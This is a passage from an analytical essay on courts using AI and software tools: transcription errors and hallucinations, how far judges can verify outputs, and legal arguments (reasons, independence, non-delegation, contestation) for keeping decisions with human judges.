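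Matthias also considers closing the gap by having a human expert verify, and take responsibility for, each result from a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He dismisses the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A courtroom always has a judge, so courts could use this solution for any output that a judge can verify.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines what happens when people do find someone to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, disconnected. Two fairly junior pilots, who had spent most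 of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, then had to fly the plane themselves. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. American news reports nevertheless concentrated on the pilots.

The rules encouraged that reading. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so only the pilot can fail. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and that wording has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying. A judge who signs a sentence after reading a risk score is in a similar position.

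Elish, however, writes about how the public and the press assign blame after an accident, and she expressly leaves legal liability aside. Decoupling describes a legal position that exists before anything goes wrong, so a judge answers for an accurate transcript as much as for a faulty one. The judge also absorbs little of the impact when a score is wrong, because independence and immunity protect judges but not pilots, and the defendant spends the extra months in prison.

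Elish thinks crumple zones tend to form right after a widely reported accident. She gives the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, as a case where none formed. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the machine. Wrong risk scores attract even less notice at first, which might also leave time for a proper investigation, but only if someone realises that one is needed.

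### Has anything shifted?

Judges have always answered for their decisions, including the parts that other people prepared. A judge may sign minutes that a clerk typed, adopt an assistant's research and rely on a psychiatrist's opinion of whether a defendant is dangerous. If any of these is wrong, an appeal court will correct the judge's decision, largely regardless of who made the original mistake. On this view, judges who use software remain accountable for their decisions in the same way.

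The objection is right that judges stay accountable, and Contini and colleagues agree that accountability "remains" with the user. Their case depends on how judges can meet that duty. A judge who doubts an assistant's memo can ask where a precedent came from, and the assistant has to explain and may lose the job if the answer is bad. In Bovens's terms, the judge is a forum for the assistant. The psychiatrist has to face questions from both sides in open court. Judges therefore used to answer for the work of people who also had to answer for it. Nobody in the courtroom has to answer for a risk score in this way, so the judge owes the parties the same duty but can no longer question whoever did the work.

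How much this matters depends on how good the older checks were. Busy judges sign memos they have barely read. The reasons a psychiatrist gives may not be the real causes of her opinion, and nobody can observe her thinking to find out. Matthias makes this comparison himself when he describes examinations and psychological tests as ways to work around people's inability to see each other's knowledge and intentions. But questioning the psychiatrist can still reveal that she read the wrong file or never met the defendant, and an appeal court can read her answers in the record. A clerk who writes memos also has a reason to be careful, because she could lose her job.

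How much is lost also depends on the tool. Little is lost when transcription software replaces a typist, because reading the minutes through was always the best way to find typing errors. But a judge who replaces a psychiatrist with an algorithmic score gives up the cross-examination and may get nothing that serves the same purpose.

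## What it takes to control an output

Contini and colleagues call it a paradox that a court can safely use a completely opaque tool if the judge can compare its input with its output, while a much simpler tool, such as a risk formula, can endanger a fair trial if the judge cannot make that comparison.

They want the user to have "reasonable control" over outputs but do not define the phrase. Their examples suggest four conditions:

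1. The judge has access to the input, such as the words that a witness spoke.
2. The judge knows enough to recognise a mismatch between the input and the output.
3. The judge has time to look for one before the output has any effect.
4. The judge has the power to correct the output or disregard it.

A court could test all of these before it adopts a tool. It could pick twenty old outputs and see whether anyone can still find the inputs. It could plant errors in sample outputs, count how many its judges catch, and measure how long they take. A judge could also try to change an output and see whether the software or a superior gets in the way. Failing any one of these tests is enough to lose control. For example, a judge with a perfect recording of a witness who spoke Romanian cannot check the transcript without knowing Romanian or finding someone who does.

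### Explanations, overrides and humans in the loop

Developers often try to make opaque tools acceptable by attaching explanations to their outputs. A program that rates a defendant as high risk might list the facts that raised the rating most. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the decision-maker verify the answer.

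Their main example is a maze. A program reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws the route, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. This is quick, and it can help even if the program makes more mistakes than the user does. The check can confirm that there is a way through, but it can't rule one out, because even if the drawn route is wrong, there may still be another.

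Most explanations describe how a program reached its answer, which is different from letting a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with advice and explanations from AI, and looked at whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. By their count, the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. In 21 of the other 24, including all four on pretrial detention or reoffending, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence level.

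This pattern may be a little too neat. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were already public. The five successes also came from mazes and question answering, where someone can point to a right answer. Many questions that judges decide have no such answer. Still, the experiments give little support to the hope that a judge who sees a tool's reasons will spot its mistakes.

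Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision whether an explanation accurately describes how the program works. A printout of every weight in a large formula would be accurate, but no judge could use it at a hearing. Contini seemed to concede in 2020 that an output nobody can check may still be acceptable if the procedure behind it is clear, though knowing the procedure may not be enough. A judge who knows the weights of a risk score can redo the sum, but a correct sum does not show that the defendant will reoffend.

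A formal right to override lets the judge correct an output but meets none of the other conditions for control. Staff in Catalan prisons may override a RisCanvi rating if they give reasons, but they have no good way to tell which ratings are wrong. Having a "human in the loop" guarantees even less, because that person may just click "approve" two hundred times a day. Contini and colleagues quote the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that human oversight may become "an empty procedural shell" that courts and agencies use to justify automation.

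### Dictated minutes and the second screen

Italian judges in civil cases used to type the minutes of a hearing themselves or write them by hand for a typist. Many now dictate them to a speech recognition program, which cuts the sound into short pieces and matches these with likely words. The judge reads the text on a screen and corrects it, and it has no legal force until the judge signs it. Many judges also have a second screen facing the lawyers and parties, who can follow the minutes as they appear and ask for changes.

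This arrangement meets all four conditions. Everybody in the room has just heard the input and can recognise a wrong word. They can read along during the hearing, so Contini and colleagues think the check adds no work. The judge can also change anything before signing.

Because the judge dictates a version of what the witness said, the second screen lets the parties check both whether the program took down the judge's words correctly and whether the judge gave a fair account of the testimony. Checking the judge's account doesn't depend on AI and would be just as useful if the judge typed the minutes, so a court that wants results like the Italian ones should perhaps buy the screen before the program.

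According to Contini and colleagues, cross-checking by the judge, lawyers and parties "zeros the risk" of a dispute over the record. They give no figures for disputes with or without the second screen, and zero seems too low. A lawyer who is preparing the next question may not be reading, and a party without a lawyer may not dare to interrupt. Opposing lawyers have a reason to catch errors that hurt their own side, but they may not care about a wrong date that becomes important only months later. There may also be fewer disputes, even if the record is wrong, because a party who watched the text appear and kept quiet will find it hard to complain afterwards.

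### A transcript without its recording

Checking the output gets much harder once the hearing is over. An appeal judge who has only the text cannot compare it with the input and can judge only whether the text is plausible. How much this matters depends on what mistakes the software makes.

Engineers usually measure transcription by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a test of a transcription program on recordings from body-worn cameras. Of 484 spoken words, the program got 84 wrong and left out 46. It also added 27 words, which brought the error rate to 32 percent.

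Clear dictation produces far fewer errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at a dictation company, tested eleven live transcription systems in October and early November 2026. Error rates ranged from 3.9 to 13.6 percent on English messages that one person read aloud in a quiet room. An Italian judge dictating minutes speaks in fairly similar conditions, but a frightened witness does not. Systems from Zoom and OpenAI did about equally well on the messages read in the quiet room, but when the speaker whispered, Zoom's system left out 28 percent of the words and OpenAI's left out 1 percent.

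Other features of the speaker and the setting also affect accuracy. When only English was selected, three of the eleven systems lost the other language in at least 86 percent of recordings that switched between two languages. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Error rates were 12 to 17 percent for these speakers and 6 to 9 percent for a control group, though the transcripts date from October 2023. Programs also have to identify who is speaking. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts the error rate for that task at 10 to 20 percent when people talk over one another, as they do in court. Dictated minutes avoid this problem because only the judge speaks to the program.

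Programs with the same error rate can make different kinds of errors. As Mansoor and colleagues point out, a 9 percent error rate could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text of eleven sentences. A reader would notice the scattered errors but probably not the missing sentence.

Programs also invent text. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short pieces of recorded interviews through OpenAI's transcription program Whisper in the spring of 2023. In one, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". On average, 1.4 percent of the transcripts contained inventions, and 38 percent of these were harmful, for example by describing violence or making up names and relationships. The pieces averaged ten seconds, so an hour of such speech would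 produce about 360 transcripts, of which about five would contain invented text.

Whisper improved later that year, and in December only 12 of the 187 pieces of audio that had produced inventions still did so. The problem no longer seems specific to OpenAI, though Koenecke and colleagues concluded that it was after finding no comparable inventions when they put the same pieces through five rival companies' services. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of such inventions labelled by people, reports that every model tested invented text, at rates between 21.4 and 43.8 percent on its audio. Rates in ordinary hearings should be much lower, because the collection exists to study inventions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) suggests that the problem could spread when developers train other models on Whisper's transcripts.

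For a court, the most worrying finding in *HALAS* may be that the invented phrases are so ordinary. On average, a model's ten most common inventions made up 55 percent of its total. "Yeah" was among the ten for every model, and "yes" for all but one. If a lawyer asks whether the witness saw the knife and the witness is silent, an invented "yes" would appear in the transcript as testimony.

Pauses in a recording make invented text more likely. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on recordings without speech. The model wrote text for 40.3 percent of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026),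 the same version of Whisper did so for 86.9 percent of the test set. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced that to 27.3 percent.

The remedies can cause errors of their own. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of phrases that the model often invents, to be removed from finished transcripts, but a filter that deletes every suspicious "thank you" could also delete real ones. Another remedy cuts out silence before the audio reaches the model. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind such a filter, its error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1 to 51.4 percent, because the filter mistook much of the whispering for silence. A court that used this kind of filter could lose answers from its quietest witnesses.

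Without the recording, the errors a reader can correct are mostly those that make no sense in context. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which anyone can see should be "orchestra violins". A fluent invented sentence or a missing "not" gives the reader no such clue.

Courts can check a transcript without anyone having to understand the model that produced it. They should keep the recording for at least as long as anyone can challenge the record, and preferably link each word to its place in the audio so that a reader can listen to a doubtful passage. They could also have the software transcribe the recording twice and compare the transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text this way, because Whisper often invented something different each time, but they missed any that came out the same in both runs.

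Deleting the audio is less of a problem when the output is not used later. *CourtNav* (2026) describes a tool for navigating long case files by voice. It does not keep the audio, but it shows the user the command it recognized and waits for a "confirm" or "cancel" before jumping to a page.

### Searching past judgments

A judge who searches for precedents knows the query and can read every judgment the software returns, but it is harder to tell whether the software left out something important. In the same way, finding a bad route through the maze does not prove that there is no good one.

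Sentenze Web, the Italian Court of Cassation's database, reduces the problem by using fixed rules, so a search for criminal judgments from 2019 returns every judgment the court has given those labels. The judge cannot check the whole collection, but does not have to, because the court is responsible for its completeness. Contini and colleagues call the search mechanical, which is true of the filters, but users can also sort the results by relevance. A judge who then reads only the first few judgments depends on whatever formula is used to rank them.

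Germany's Smart Sentencing project is less easy to control. Researchers labelled many criminal judgments, including facts that the judgments did not expressly take into account, such as the defendant's income and number of children. The software learned from these labels how to label new judgments. A judge who checks the proposed labels has excellent control over them, because the person who wrote a judgment is best placed to say what it means.

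The judge has much less control when searching the collection before passing a new sentence. The program shows how courts have punished similar crimes and lets the judge read the judgments, but it does not show how it selected them. Suppose it finds twelve comparable burglaries with an average sentence of 14 months and misses eight others with an average of 8 months. The average for all twenty is (12 × 14 + 8 × 8) / 20, or 11.6 months. A judge could read all twelve judgments, find no errors, and still get an average that is 2.4 months too high.

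Contini and colleagues worry that irrelevant or undesirable factors could distort the program's suggestions even when every judgment is classified correctly. For example, a judge may truthfully confirm that a defendant was poor and had two children without knowing whether the program uses those facts to decide which burglaries are "similar". The judge can limit the damage by reading the judgments and comparing their facts with the case at hand, as the developers intend, instead of copying the average.

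### Why judges may skip the check

Whether anyone checks an output often depends on how long the check takes. Suppose a judge needs 30 minutes to write up a hearing by hand and 10 minutes to dictate it. If checking the text takes less than 20 minutes, the software saves time. Reading the dictated text as it appears takes hardly any extra time. Checking a full transcript of a three-hour hearing against the recording takes at least three hours, so few judges will do it without a particular reason. Checking a psychological risk assessment properly might mean doing the assessment again, in which case the tool saves no time.

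Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree. They think a program that drew only 90 percent of the route through a maze could still help, because the user would have less left to work out. Courts can reduce the work of checking in similar ways, such as by highlighting the words to which the transcription software gave the lowest confidence scores. This would not flag mistakes that received high scores, and a judge might stop reading the text that isn't highlighted.

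Better software can make checking less rewarding. If it takes three minutes to check the labels on a judgment and one judgment in ten has an error, a judge finds an error for every half hour of checking. If only one in a hundred has an error, finding one takes five hours. A judge who has found nothing wrong all week may reasonably wonder whether to continue, but the remaining errors can be just as serious for the people they affect.

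Judges who check the labels in Smart Sentencing also get little in return, because the work benefits other judges who will search the collection later. Contini and colleagues expect that busy, unmotivated judges may upload their judgments without checking the labels, or not upload them at all. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whom Fok and Weld cite, included motivation among the conditions for a group member with the right answer to convince the others. Judges too may need motivation, in addition to the input, the knowledge and the time.

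People also get used to approving outputs. Contini and colleagues use the French term *effet moutonnier* (roughly "sheep effect"), borrowed from Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue, to describe users going along with an algorithm's suggestions without really checking them. Well-written output can encourage this. In *Automation as Delegation of Power*, Carnat warns that people may trust legal text from a language model too much because it sounds authoritative, even when it is wrong. But people also accept plain numbers unchecked, as thousands did with the totals on Form E, which they could have checked by hand.

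### Checking by the whole court section

To stop judges from approving labels passively, Contini and colleagues suggest that court sections, the groups of judges within a court who handle similar cases, use Smart Sentencing together. The judges would analyse the case law and check one another's classifications. This could reveal inconsistencies that no judge would notice alone, such as one judge classifying a theft from a locked garage as burglary when a colleague does not. A section can also set aside an afternoon for the work, so that the most conscientious judge does not end up doing it all.

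If every judge starts from the program's suggestion, six judges may agree only because they all accepted the same mistake. It would be better for two of them to label a sample of judgments without seeing the suggestions and then compare results. Even if the section finds no errors in a random sample of 60 judgments, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

Contini and colleagues hope that a section could also control the relation between inputs and outputs. Comparing labels is not enough, because a search can miss relevant judgments even when every label is right. The judges could instead list, for example, every burglary sentence their court passed last year and check which ones the program finds. This would expose the eight missing judgments in the example above if they came from the same court, but it would not work for judgments from other courts that the section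 had never seen. If the algorithm keeps changing as judges confirm or correct its labels, a test done in March may no longer be valid in June.

Even a good test of this kind only audits the tool. Judges can learn from it how far to trust the program in general, but not whether its list in a particular burglary case is complete. Contini and colleagues accept that sections cannot do everything and want third parties to check the program for bias, both before courts adopt it and while they use it. They also admit that all this costs money and makes the system less efficient, so the benefits would have to justify it.

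Finland has an older example of judges working together on sentencing. Its unofficial guidelines for drunk driving use a table to suggest a penalty based on factors such as the driver's blood alcohol and earlier offences. Judges write and update the guidelines themselves after open discussion, and anyone can read the table and see why it gives a certain result. Although the guidelines are not binding, some Finnish judges worried that they would restrict judges' discretion too much.

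## Why the decision must be the judge's own

Few people mind if a program types the minutes of a hearing and the judge checks them, but most lawyers would mind if a program chose the sentence, even if the judge reviewed it and found it reasonable. Legal theorists defend this intuition by appealing to the duty to give reasons, judicial independence, the rule that judicial power belongs to a person, and the parties' right to challenge whatever influenced the court. All four arguments face much the same objection, that human judges already do what the argument is used to condemn.

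### Reasons and hunches

The argument from reasons starts from the premise that a judgment can be justified only by grounds that the judge can state and defend. A judge who adopts a program's output without knowing what supports it has no such grounds for that part of the decision, so that part is unjustified even if it is right. If a judge gives a burglar 14 months because a program suggested it, and the burglar asks why he did not get 10, the judge can only point to the program.

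The same holds for copying other judges. Gioia, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and judicial independence*, argues that a court may rely on an earlier judgment but has to explain why, rather than simply refer to it. On her view, a program that reports what other courts did gives the judge material for an argument, but the judge still has to make it.

The objection is that a judge may also decide on a hunch and look for grounds afterwards. An appeal court reviews only the grounds, so if those are good, it seems not to matter whether the result came from a hunch or a program.

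Researchers who do not share this objection provide some unusually direct evidence for it. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions*, by Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix, reports on 80 criminal cases in Italy. The research team shadowed and interviewed 40 judges and 34 prosecutors, watched 158 hearings and sat in on 47 deliberations. In one deliberation, three judges had to decide whether to believe a woman who accused her former partner of violence and sexual assault. They tried to picture the relationship from both sides, asking, for instance, why he had grabbed her handbag. They concluded that he had no interest in the bag and had not accepted the separation.

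None of this is in the written judgment. There the judges find the woman's account consistent and free of animosity, and list the witnesses, e-mails, medical certificate and police record that support it. These grounds are real, and an appeal court can check them. But they leave out part of what persuaded the judges, so an appeal court that upholds the judgment approves the stated justification without seeing all the reasoning that led to the decision.

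A defender of the argument can reply that the search for grounds sometimes fails. A judge who feels sure that a witness lied, but finds three documents that support the witness's account, has to think again. The duty to give reasons is therefore a useful check on findings of fact and points of law, but it is a weak check on numbers, because a competent judge could write respectable grounds for 10, 14 or 18 months on the same facts. Scores and suggested sentences have their effect on these numbers, and if the program supplies the number, the judge's reasons may play no part in choosing it.

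### Influence without authority

Gioia states the first premise of the argument from independence: "Nobody and nothing can tell the judge what to do, except the law." The second premise is that whoever sets a tool's weights influences the decisions made with it. If the law has not given that person this power, the influence is undue.

A designer who doubles the points for unemployment raises the risk score of every jobless defendant. A minister who asked judges to be harder on the unemployed would cause a scandal, though the request might have less effect. Contini objects to COMPAS on this ground, since a private company wrote its rules for estimating risk. Gentile, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, argues more generally that courts expose themselves to the "ordering power of technology" when they build automation into their work.

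This can happen without anyone intending it, since the designer may only have wanted better predictions. Gioia also distinguishes independence from impartiality, which concerns the judge's attitude to the parties and the dispute. She thinks people could, at least in theory, build AI that favours impartiality more than a judge with passions and convictions does. A court might then lose some independence but gain some impartiality, and it is not obvious that it would always be worse off.

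The main objection is that many other things steer judges, including precedents, sentencing guidelines and the people in the courtroom. Lahti and Sutela, in *Sentences and prosecutors' demands for aggravated drunk driving in Finland*, found that sentences largely follow what the prosecutor asks for, although judges weigh some circumstances differently. Colleagues may matter as well. NSfK's *Exploring backgrounds of regional sentencing disparities in the Nordic context* (2025) used 10,481 sentences for aggravated drunk driving to examine how well an American theory fits Nordic courts. The theory treats courts as communities shaped by their surroundings and by the people who work in them. A judge whose colleagues all jail second offenders will probably start doing it too, even though no statute authorises the habit.

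Most of these influences can be challenged in ways that a secret weight cannot. A precedent comes with reasons, so a judge can explain why it does not fit the case. A prosecutor demands a sentence in open court, where the defence can answer. Local habit offers neither reasons nor a chance to answer, but that is a fault in human courts and hardly a reason to add another. Sentencing guidelines are the hardest to distinguish from a risk score, because they too can turn a few facts about a defendant into a number.

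### A penalty table that judges wrote

Finland's unofficial drunk-driving guidelines, which judges draw up and discuss openly, make a good test. ETSC's *Drink-driving fact file*, from the European Transport Safety Council, lists Finnish penalties by blood alcohol, which gives an idea of how such a table works. Some of its rows are:

| Blood alcohol (grams per litre) | Prison term | Driving ban, first offence | Driving ban, repeat offence |
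|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.49 | under 45 days | 7 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | 45 to 59 days | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2.0 to 2.49 | 60 to 79 days | 10 months | 18 months |
| 2.5 to 2.99 | 4 months | 12 months | 20 months |

Anyone can see the odd jump in the prison term, from at most 79 days at 2.49 grams to four months at 2.5 grams. There may be a good reason for it, but a lawyer whose client's amount measured 2.51 grams knows what to dispute. If the same jump were inside a secret formula, it could go unnoticed for years.

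Contini and colleagues contrast the Finnish guidelines with COMPAS. They note that the guidelines have declared aims (fewer unconditional prison sentences and smaller disparities) and that the whole process stays within the judiciary. Judges may also depart from the result. Which of these features makes the guidelines acceptable?

The right to depart cannot be enough, since judges may also depart from a COMPAS score. Publication alone would not be enough either. If courts began to use a table of penalties published by a private firm, everybody could see the jump at 2.5 grams, but the firm would still be making sentencing policy. If a committee of judges wrote a secret formula, the policy would come from judges, but the judge in the courtroom could not tell whether the formula suited the driver being sentenced.

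Together, though, the features let a judge disagree for good reasons. For example, if a drunk man moved his car ten metres to let an ambulance through, a judge who knows that the penalties are meant to reflect how dangerous the driving was can say that this drive posed very little danger and give a lighter sentence for that reason.

The guidelines are unofficial, so they have no legal authority over anyone's sentence. Anyone who accepts them has to give up the strict version of the argument's premise, that every influence without legal authority is undue. A more plausible version is that an influence is undue if the judge cannot see what it is based on and weigh it. That version rules out a secret score but would allow one that judges designed, published and could explain.

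Finnish judges do not seem to have begun simply copying sentences, since research has still found regional differences in the punishments for aggravated drunk driving. These differences are reassuring about judges' independence but less so about equal treatment.

### What a law clerk can do

The non-delegation argument is that a judge may not let a program decide. A constitution gives judicial power to particular people, who take office through a set procedure, and someone who holds a power personally may not hand it to another without permission. Gioia notes that some scholars consider it unconstitutional to replace a human judge with a machine, and a few statutes now expressly reserve decisions to humans.

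In many courts, a young lawyer working as a clerk writes the first draft of a judgment, and the judge edits and signs it. Nobody appointed the clerk to decide cases, but the practice can be defended on the ground that the clerk only drafts and the judge decides. The same defence applies to a program whose draft a judge signs, so any difference between the two must lie in what a clerk can do and a program cannot.

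A judge can question a clerk about a draft she wrote. The judge can also ask a language model the same questions and get a fluent answer, but that answer is new text and may not describe what produced the draft. The clerk's answer may also be unreliable, since people misremember and want to please their boss. Still, she read the file, and the judge can ask her to show the page she relied on.

A clerk can also volunteer doubts, for example by telling the judge the next morning that she no longer believes her own draft. Software can attach a confidence level to its output, which could well be more useful than the word of a clerk too proud to admit doubt, but a judge would need to know how often outputs with that level turn out to be right.

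A clerk who fears dismissal has to be careful with every file. A court can cancel a software contract too, but a supplier worries about its overall record and can tolerate a few bad drafts.

These differences are partly matters of degree, and better software may narrow them. Another difference may grow as software spreads, because judges who use the same program may all get the same mistake. When ten judges rely on ten clerks, the mistakes vary, and some will show up because the judgments conflict. If the appeal court uses the same program as the judges below it, a shared mistake could start to look like settled law.

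The comparison with clerks is also weaker than it seems. Some judges do sign a clerk's draft without reading it, but this improperly delegates the decision.

A more serious limit of the non-delegation argument is that a legislature can usually reassign small powers. Drawing on his experience as a part-time Crown Court judge in England, Buckland suggests in *AI, Judges and Judgement* that a trained court clerk or a sophisticated algorithm could handle thousands of formulaic matters, such as guilty pleas, simple traffic offences and online money claims. If Parliament gave the clerk that power by statute, the clerk would no longer be exercising the judge's power. Non-delegation is therefore a reason for courts not to hand over decisions on their own initiative, but whether Parliament would be wise to do so depends on the other arguments.

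### What the parties can attack

According to the argument from contestation, the parties must be able to challenge whatever influenced the court's decision. They cannot challenge something they cannot see or understand, so a court should not let it influence the decision. European human rights law already gives some support to this argument, since the right to a fair trial includes access to the relevant documents the court holds.

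Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, set out several theories of why contestation matters. On a utilitarian view, it makes decisions more accurate by correcting errors, as when a defendant points out that he has two convictions and not three. On other views, a hearing shows respect for people as rational agents or as members of a community, and this has value even if the result never changes. If accuracy is all that matters, a court could in principle replace some hearings with a very good audit, but the person who wanted to speak would then be denied the respect that a hearing shows.

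Perhaps disclosure is enough. If both sides receive the score, the inputs and the formula, they can challenge them even if the judge could not check the tool alone. Courts treat DNA evidence roughly like this. Few judges could calculate a match probability, but they can listen to two experts argue about one.

How much disclosure helps depends on what a court is able to disclose. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe ADELE, a pilot system that analyses case law and predicts outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges. It comes with a general explanation of how it works but cannot explain specific predictions. A litigant could use the general explanation to argue that the tool is unreliable, but could not find out what went wrong in their own case. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merit, gives reasons for specific outputs. But those reasons may be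 only a plausible account of the output, so refuting them may not address what actually produced it.

Someone must also be able to rule on the challenges that disclosure makes possible. If the defence argues that a formula gives too much weight to youth, the judge has to understand the argument well enough to accept or reject it, and must then be free to disregard the score. So disclosure works only if the judge still has a good deal of control over the decision. The parties and their experts can help the judge understand the argument, but a defendant on legal aid may not have an expert.

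Human influences on a court can be just as hard to challenge. The parties don't see the clerk's memo, and they can't cross-examine a judge's hunch. In the Italian study, a judge whom the researchers call Lina had found a way to reduce the problem. When a 17-year-old witness in a rape case struggled to speak, Lina described aloud for the minutes how the girl touched her neck, stopped, and looked for her therapist's hand. The parties could object on the spot if they thought the description was wrong, and an appeal court would have a firmer basis for review than Lina's impression. A court that used a score could do something similar by saying openly, before it decides, how the score had affected its view.

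The philosopher John Danaher has a broader worry about "algocracy", in which algorithms structure public decisions in ways that leave people less room to take part or object. According to Flórez Rojas (2025) in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, Danaher thinks this threatens the legitimacy of government, and he doubts that people can resist such systems or adapt to them without losing something valuable, such as efficiency. Flórez Rojas adds that citizens who cannot understand or challenge a tool have to trust the institution that uses it. Such trust may be enough while the court is well regarded, but it does not help anyone find mistakes.

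### Law as text and law as data

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt explains why contestation might weaken even if a program's predictions were excellent. Law as people know it is "text-driven", because it developed alongside writing and the printing press, and words leave room for argument. For example, Italian law treats theft more severely if it involves "violence against things". People can disagree over whether that covers breaking branches off a tree, and a court settles the matter after hearing both sides.

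"Data-driven" law would rest on patterns that software finds in past cases. A program might report that courts found violence in 83 percent of similar thefts. A lawyer can dispute a reading of the word "violence", but can dispute the 83 percent only by questioning how the program counted. McBride, who builds on Hildebrandt, describes this as a move from law to statistics.

A supporter of prediction software might argue that law is supposed to be predictable, and Hildebrandt partly agrees. She writes that people cannot act if they have no idea of the effects of their actions, and that nobody can hold them accountable for what they could not have foreseen. But citizens mostly foresee legal consequences by knowing roughly what words such as "contract" and "theft" mean, so a prediction that only a program can make would be of little help to them.

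McBride also argues that machine learning systems do not engage in legal reasoning, however good their output looks. Her examples stop at GPT-4, and it would be risky to base the case for human judges on what software cannot do. Her more durable argument is that a judgment changes people's legal position because an authorised person pronounced it in the proper way, much as a marriage depends on who conducts it. A program's draft therefore has no legal effect until a judge adopts it. A statute could give the program's output that effect, so this argument too leaves the final decision to the legislature.

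McBride takes part of this from Bruno Latour's ethnography of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Latour holds that in law it matters who speaks and how. Before judges rule, they hesitate and retrace the links that tie a ruling to the file, the statutes and earlier decisions. McBride finds nothing like this in a program that generates text from statistical patterns.

One of the Italian deliberations shows such hesitation. Six people were accused of stealing mimosa from a private garden on Women's Day, when Italians give it as a present. The judge, whom the researchers call Ines, read the police report, noted the broken branches and said there was "really nothing to do". Then she read the defence brief, which argued that the six had never taken possession of the flowers because the police were watching.

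Ines found a ruling by the Court of Cassation that seemed to support the defence. A man had moved goods from another person's car to his own, and the court had called it only an attempt. Ines compared the case to shoplifting while a security guard watches. She kept searching and found a 2018 ruling that a theft is complete once the thief has full control of the goods, even briefly. She went back to the facts and noticed that the police had seen only part of the theft and that branches were already in the car when they arrived. She decided that the theft was complete.

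Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix use the case to argue that doubt and curiosity are part of legal reasoning, and that predictive systems lose the details that this reasoning depends on because they learn from finished judgments. The example is good, but it can also be used against their argument. Ines's doubts enabled her to answer the defence but did not change the result. She also found both rulings by searching on a computer, so better search software might have helped her to doubt.

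Another of their cases is harder for software. A prosecutor, "Stefano", received a police report about a man who had shaken his small daughter while threatening his wife. The report had too little detail for him to know what had happened, so he had the woman brought to his office that afternoon. He concluded from her account that the marriage had broken down amid poverty and quarrels, but that he could not prove the habitual violence that the Italian offence requires. He asked for a restraining order. The same article mentions a Chinese system that was supposed to choose charges with 97 percent accuracy from written descriptions of cases. Such a system would have had only the report, as would most prosecutors, who rarely have time to see complainants themselves.

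The study shows that empathy and doubt play a part in how these judges and prosecutors decide. It does not measure whether they decide better as a result. Empathy can mislead, for instance if a judge finds it easier to imagine the life of a witness from a similar background.

### Following the herd

The herd behaviour that Garapon and Lassègue call the *effet moutonnier* could also make case law as a whole more rigid. According to Contini's account of their 2018 book on digital justice, judges may follow whatever line of case law the algorithm identifies. Each judgment that does so then goes into the database and strengthens that line.

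This could happen quickly. In a hypothetical example, 100 judges disagree about whether tenants can claim compensation for a broken lift, with 60 in favour and 40 against. A program then shows every judge the majority view. If half of the dissenters give in each year, their number falls from 40 to 20 and then to 10. After two years the program reports 90 percent agreement, although nobody has offered a new argument, and a newly appointed judge will take the question as settled.

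Gioia's account of legal certainty explains what has gone wrong. She thinks certainty comes from the whole set of interpretations by individual judges, each of whom adds something to the last. Agreement among 90 judges is impressive if each has thought about lifts and tenants, but if 30 of them copied, their agreement adds little to that of the other 60.

A supreme court can produce the same uniformity with a single ruling, and most lawyers regard that as its job. But it gives reasons that a later litigant can challenge, and it can reverse itself, whereas a majority formed by copying offers no reasons to challenge. For now this is a prediction, and Contini presents it only as a risk.

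### The case for consistency

Defenders of AI adjudication can point to inconsistency among independent human judges today. Buckland cites research on American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Unless the applicants were very different, much depended on which judge heard the case. An applicant who lost before the stricter judge would take no comfort in knowing that the decision was the judge's own.

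Metikoš and van Domselaar name the American law professor Eugene Volokh among those who think AI could improve the quality and reach of adjudication. In his 2019 article "Chief Justice Robots", he proposes judging an AI judge by its results. If a program regularly wrote more persuasive opinions than human judges do, he would in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgement lay behind the opinions. This follows the objection to the argument from reasons to its conclusion that if an appeal court looks only at the stated grounds, it should not matter whether a person or a program wrote them.

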